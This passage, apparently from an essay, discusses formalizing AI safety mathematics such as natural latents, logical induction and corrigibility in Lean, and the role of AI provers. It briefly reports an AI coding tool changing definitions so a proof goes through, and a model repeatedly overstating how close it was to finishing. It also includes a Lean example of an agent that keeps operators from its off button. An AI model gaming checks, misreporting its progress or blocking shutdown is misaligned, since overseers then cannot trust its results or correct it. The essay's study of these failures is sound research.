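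Wentworth and Lorell's proof replaced V with a new latent, drawn at random from the distribution of V given one of the observed variables. One redundancy condition then holds exactly, and a lemma was supposed to show that the other doesn't get much worse. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found counterexamples to the lemma in which nearly all the probability is on one outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own calculations but dismissed them as numerical error. They then thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

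They considered whether they had been measuring errors the wrong way. Two weeks later, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the lemma for a different measure of error. Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture and obtained partial results. For instance, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* notes that any function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y), so every such function nearly meets the redundancy conditions if X and Y nearly determine each other.

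In August 2026 Lorell announced a Lean proof of the conjecture with the original measure of error and C = 1771. He had spent about a month trying ways to get language models to formalize and prove it. He didn't publish a version in ordinary language and hadn't studied closely how the proof works.

The check of the statement was unusually strong because another researcher had formalized the conjecture without AI before Lorell's announcement. A little extra code connected Lorell's proof to this independent statement, and the result passed Lean's comparator, so nobody has to trust an AI system's description of what it proved.

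Other people then used AI systems to lower the constant to 698, 517 and 96, and then below 7, with Lean proofs. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.84, but one contributor has since found an example that puts it above 2. The calculation for that example uses exact arithmetic on a computer, not Lean. The remaining problem is to find the best constant, which lies between 2 and 7.

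In the same discussion, one contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ has a mediation error no larger than V's and redundancy errors at most a constant times V's. A reader posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5. In it, X is a fair coin toss, Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time, and V reveals X with probability 1% and is otherwise blank.

1. V's redundancy errors add up to 1% of H(X|Y), or about 0.005 bits.
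2. V removes 1% of the information that X and Y share. A constant Γ removes none, so its mediation error is too large.
3. Every other function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at least H(X|Y) in total, about 0.47 bits. This is 100 times V's error.

Replacing 1% with a smaller number makes the ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant works. The contributor agreed that the stronger version was false. The counterexample depends on the requirement that Γ's mediation error not exceed V's at all, and a slightly weaker version might still be true.

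The other question was whether the result extends to more than two variables. A contributor obtained a Lean proof, mainly with GPT-5.6, and reported checking the statements and definitions. When someone asked how the theorem measured errors, the contributor noticed that it was about the wrong kind of latent. With many variables, redundancy can mean that any single variable is enough to determine the latent, or only that all but one together are enough to determine it. The contributor had intended the first meaning but proved a theorem about the second. The project now covers both.

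These successes don't show how often such attempts work. One researcher had spent about two weeks on the same conjecture with Anthropic's Claude Fable, which produced a similar claimed result. When asked to formalize it, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, repeatedly estimating that it needed only a few more sessions. The researcher gave up after another week. Another person had repeatedly used leftover computing allowance on the problem without success.

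### Precise on paper

For logical induction, the existence theorem is the natural first target, but the later self-trust theorem is the most relevant to trust. It is roughly that, conditional on its price for a sentence φ being above p on some future day, a logical inductor already assigns φ a probability of at least p, with an error that vanishes over time. The inductor relies on its future prices because they will be based on more computation.

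An obvious way to formalize this theorem, using a plain condition "if the future price is above p", would give the prover a false statement. Let φ be the sentence "on the future day, the price of φ will be below 50 cents". If the price on that day is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor should consider φ very unlikely given such a price. The theorem on paper avoids this by using a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the future price passes p.

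The statement requires a definition of expected values for quantities that depend on unproved sentences, in addition to the markets, traders and efficient computations that the existence theorem requires.

The basic question for infra-Bayesian agents is which sets of hypotheses they can learn. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, first defines learnability for ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for its environment. A set of environments is learnable if an agent that doesn't know which one it is in can make its average regret approach zero in all of them as it plans further and further ahead.

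Some sets are not learnable because of traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose one of two doors locks the agent in forever with no reward. If the agent doesn't know which one, it can find out only by risking the trap, so no policy does well in both environments. In infra-Bayesian theory each hypothesis is a set of environments, so the definitions of regret and learnability have to use the worst case within that set.

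"Which hypotheses are learnable?" is a research question, not yet a statement to prove. To hand it to a prover, someone would have to propose a condition and conjecture that every set of hypotheses meeting it is learnable. A version with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses would avoid most of the measure theory and be a good test of the definitions.

The way definitions are written also affects whether a prover can use them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post from January 2026, describes a user of the prover Aristotle who had set up theorems in Lean so that they could refer to each other. This made the proof much harder than necessary, but the prover kept the setup and spent over 24 hours on a nearly hopeless task. A new library should therefore include some easy proofs before anyone gives it to a prover.

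### No agreed statement

Some agent designs that can approve successors have precise theorems on paper, such as Soares's result about causal graphs, and these belong in class B. The general problem of self-trust belongs in class C because it is unclear what would count as a solution. For example, Fallenstein and Kumar's approach works if the designers assume many large cardinals and the goal is a safety rule that could fail only after finitely many updates. Whether that solves the problem depends on which assumptions and goals one considers acceptable for a real agent.

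A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. A first attempt at a definition might be that the agent shuts down whenever someone presses the off button. In Lean, with a history as a complete record of what happens:

```lean
def Corrigible {History : Type}
    (possible pressed shutsDown : History → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ h, possible h → pressed h → shutsDown h

theorem button_guard_is_corrigible {History : Type}
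    (possible pressed shutsDown : History → Prop)
    (guarded : ∀ h, possible h → ¬ pressed h) :
    Corrigible possible pressed shutsDown :=
  fun h hp hb => absurd hb (guarded h hp)
```

`possible` picks out the histories that can occur with this agent. The theorem is that an agent that always keeps people away from the button is corrigible, though a definition of corrigibility should exclude such an agent.

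An added condition that the agent must never make it less likely that someone presses the button would exclude honest agents, because truthfully answering a worried operator's question may have that effect. Allowing only honest influence requires a definition of honesty, and probably one of manipulation. A prover can show that a proposed definition admits a bad agent or excludes a good one, but people have to decide which agents are good.

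### A proposal to write the statements by hand

In 2026 a mathematician with some Lean experience applied for funding on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, to formalize mathematics from AI safety. The possible sources include the work of Wentworth, Kosoy and the non-profit LawZero, as well as older MIRI research such as logical induction and quantilizers (agents that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one).

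For each theorem or conjecture, the applicant would produce:

1. a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with only the definitions and statements
2. notes on any differences from the original source
3. a Lean file written by a person, with `sorry` for the proofs and sanity lemmas to test the definitions
4. where possible, a second Lean file with proofs, mostly by AI systems
5. the settings needed to compare the two files with comparator

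The applicant wanted people to write the statements because no tool can reliably tell whether an AI system has formalized a statement faithfully. The applicant had also seen Claude Code change definitions to make a proof easier. A commenter on the January 2026 post also has people write the statements, because human mistakes are at least hopefully random. This method works best when statements are much shorter than their proofs. If there was time, the applicant also wanted to test how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations, and to pay bounties for Lean proofs that pass comparator.

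The minimum budget was $7,000 for two months and the maximum was $30,000 for six months, mostly for the applicant's salary. AI use would have cost $200 a month under the smaller budget and up to $500 a month under the larger one. The project page lists no bids.

According to the applicant, the main weakness of the idea is that theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that there is no good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

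Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, is making a much larger bet on automating theory. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, and include Irving, who formalized the debate theorem. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. But Resolution writes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It expects people and AI systems to build theories together at first, because autonomous runs like those on the Erdős problems need a large set of well-defined problems.

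### Does the field need proofs or definitions?

Sceptics argue that formalization does little for agent foundations at this stage. Many of the field's theorems have short proofs (Payor's lemma takes five lines), so a computer has little to check. A proof assistant also takes the assumptions as given, while most of the work in a young field goes into finding the right ones. *Agent foundations*, an essay subtitled "not really math, not really science", points out that mathematics, as people usually describe it, doesn't require axioms to reflect anything real. A definition of a corrigible agent does need to reflect something real, which a proof can't establish.

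Supporters reply that writing a definition formally exposes assumptions that a reader of ordinary prose would miss. One suggestion is to list the assumptions each approach to alignment needs, compare the approaches on that basis, and then try to replace the broadest assumptions with better-supported ones. Supporters also argue that provers are improving quickly, so a stock of formal conjectures would let researchers use each new prover immediately. OpenAI's ten proofs show what this could look like. The problems were already defined and needed only a proof, and Willison reports that OpenAI chose ones where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade.

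The history of natural latents contradicts the claim that there is little to check. Two specialists believed a false lemma for about two months, closed a bounty because of it and planned further work that relied on it. Lean would not have accepted the lemma. The eventual proof also had conceptual value. The failure had made Wentworth and Lorell doubt their measure of error, but the proof showed that the conjecture is true with the original measure, which removes one reason to abandon that measure.

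The evidence that formal definitions expose hidden assumptions is weaker. The contributor who extended the result to many variables read the formal definitions, approved them and still missed that they described the wrong kind of latent. Li's continuity axiom is a similar case. Both mistakes were visible in the code, but writing it didn't reveal them. Proving something about a specific example, such as the agent that guards its off button, is a better test of a definition. Formalization would therefore help most with class C problems if researchers used it to test many candidate definitions against examples, instead of proving long theorems from one.

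The natural latents case supports the argument for building a stock of conjectures stated in Lean. Someone had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, so it took only a little extra code to confirm that Lorell's proof was about the right statement. Writing the statement took far less work than the proof and would have been useful whichever system found the proof.

It is harder to say how much the field learned. Lorell wants a simpler proof with a smaller constant, because he expects a proof of a loose bound to rely on steps that don't explain why the theorem is true. In 2025 he and Wentworth expected the result to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents, and planned to stop using stochastic ones. But a contributor who helped improve the 2026 proof doubted that the problem was especially important to that research programme, and had worked on it mainly as a fun challenge.
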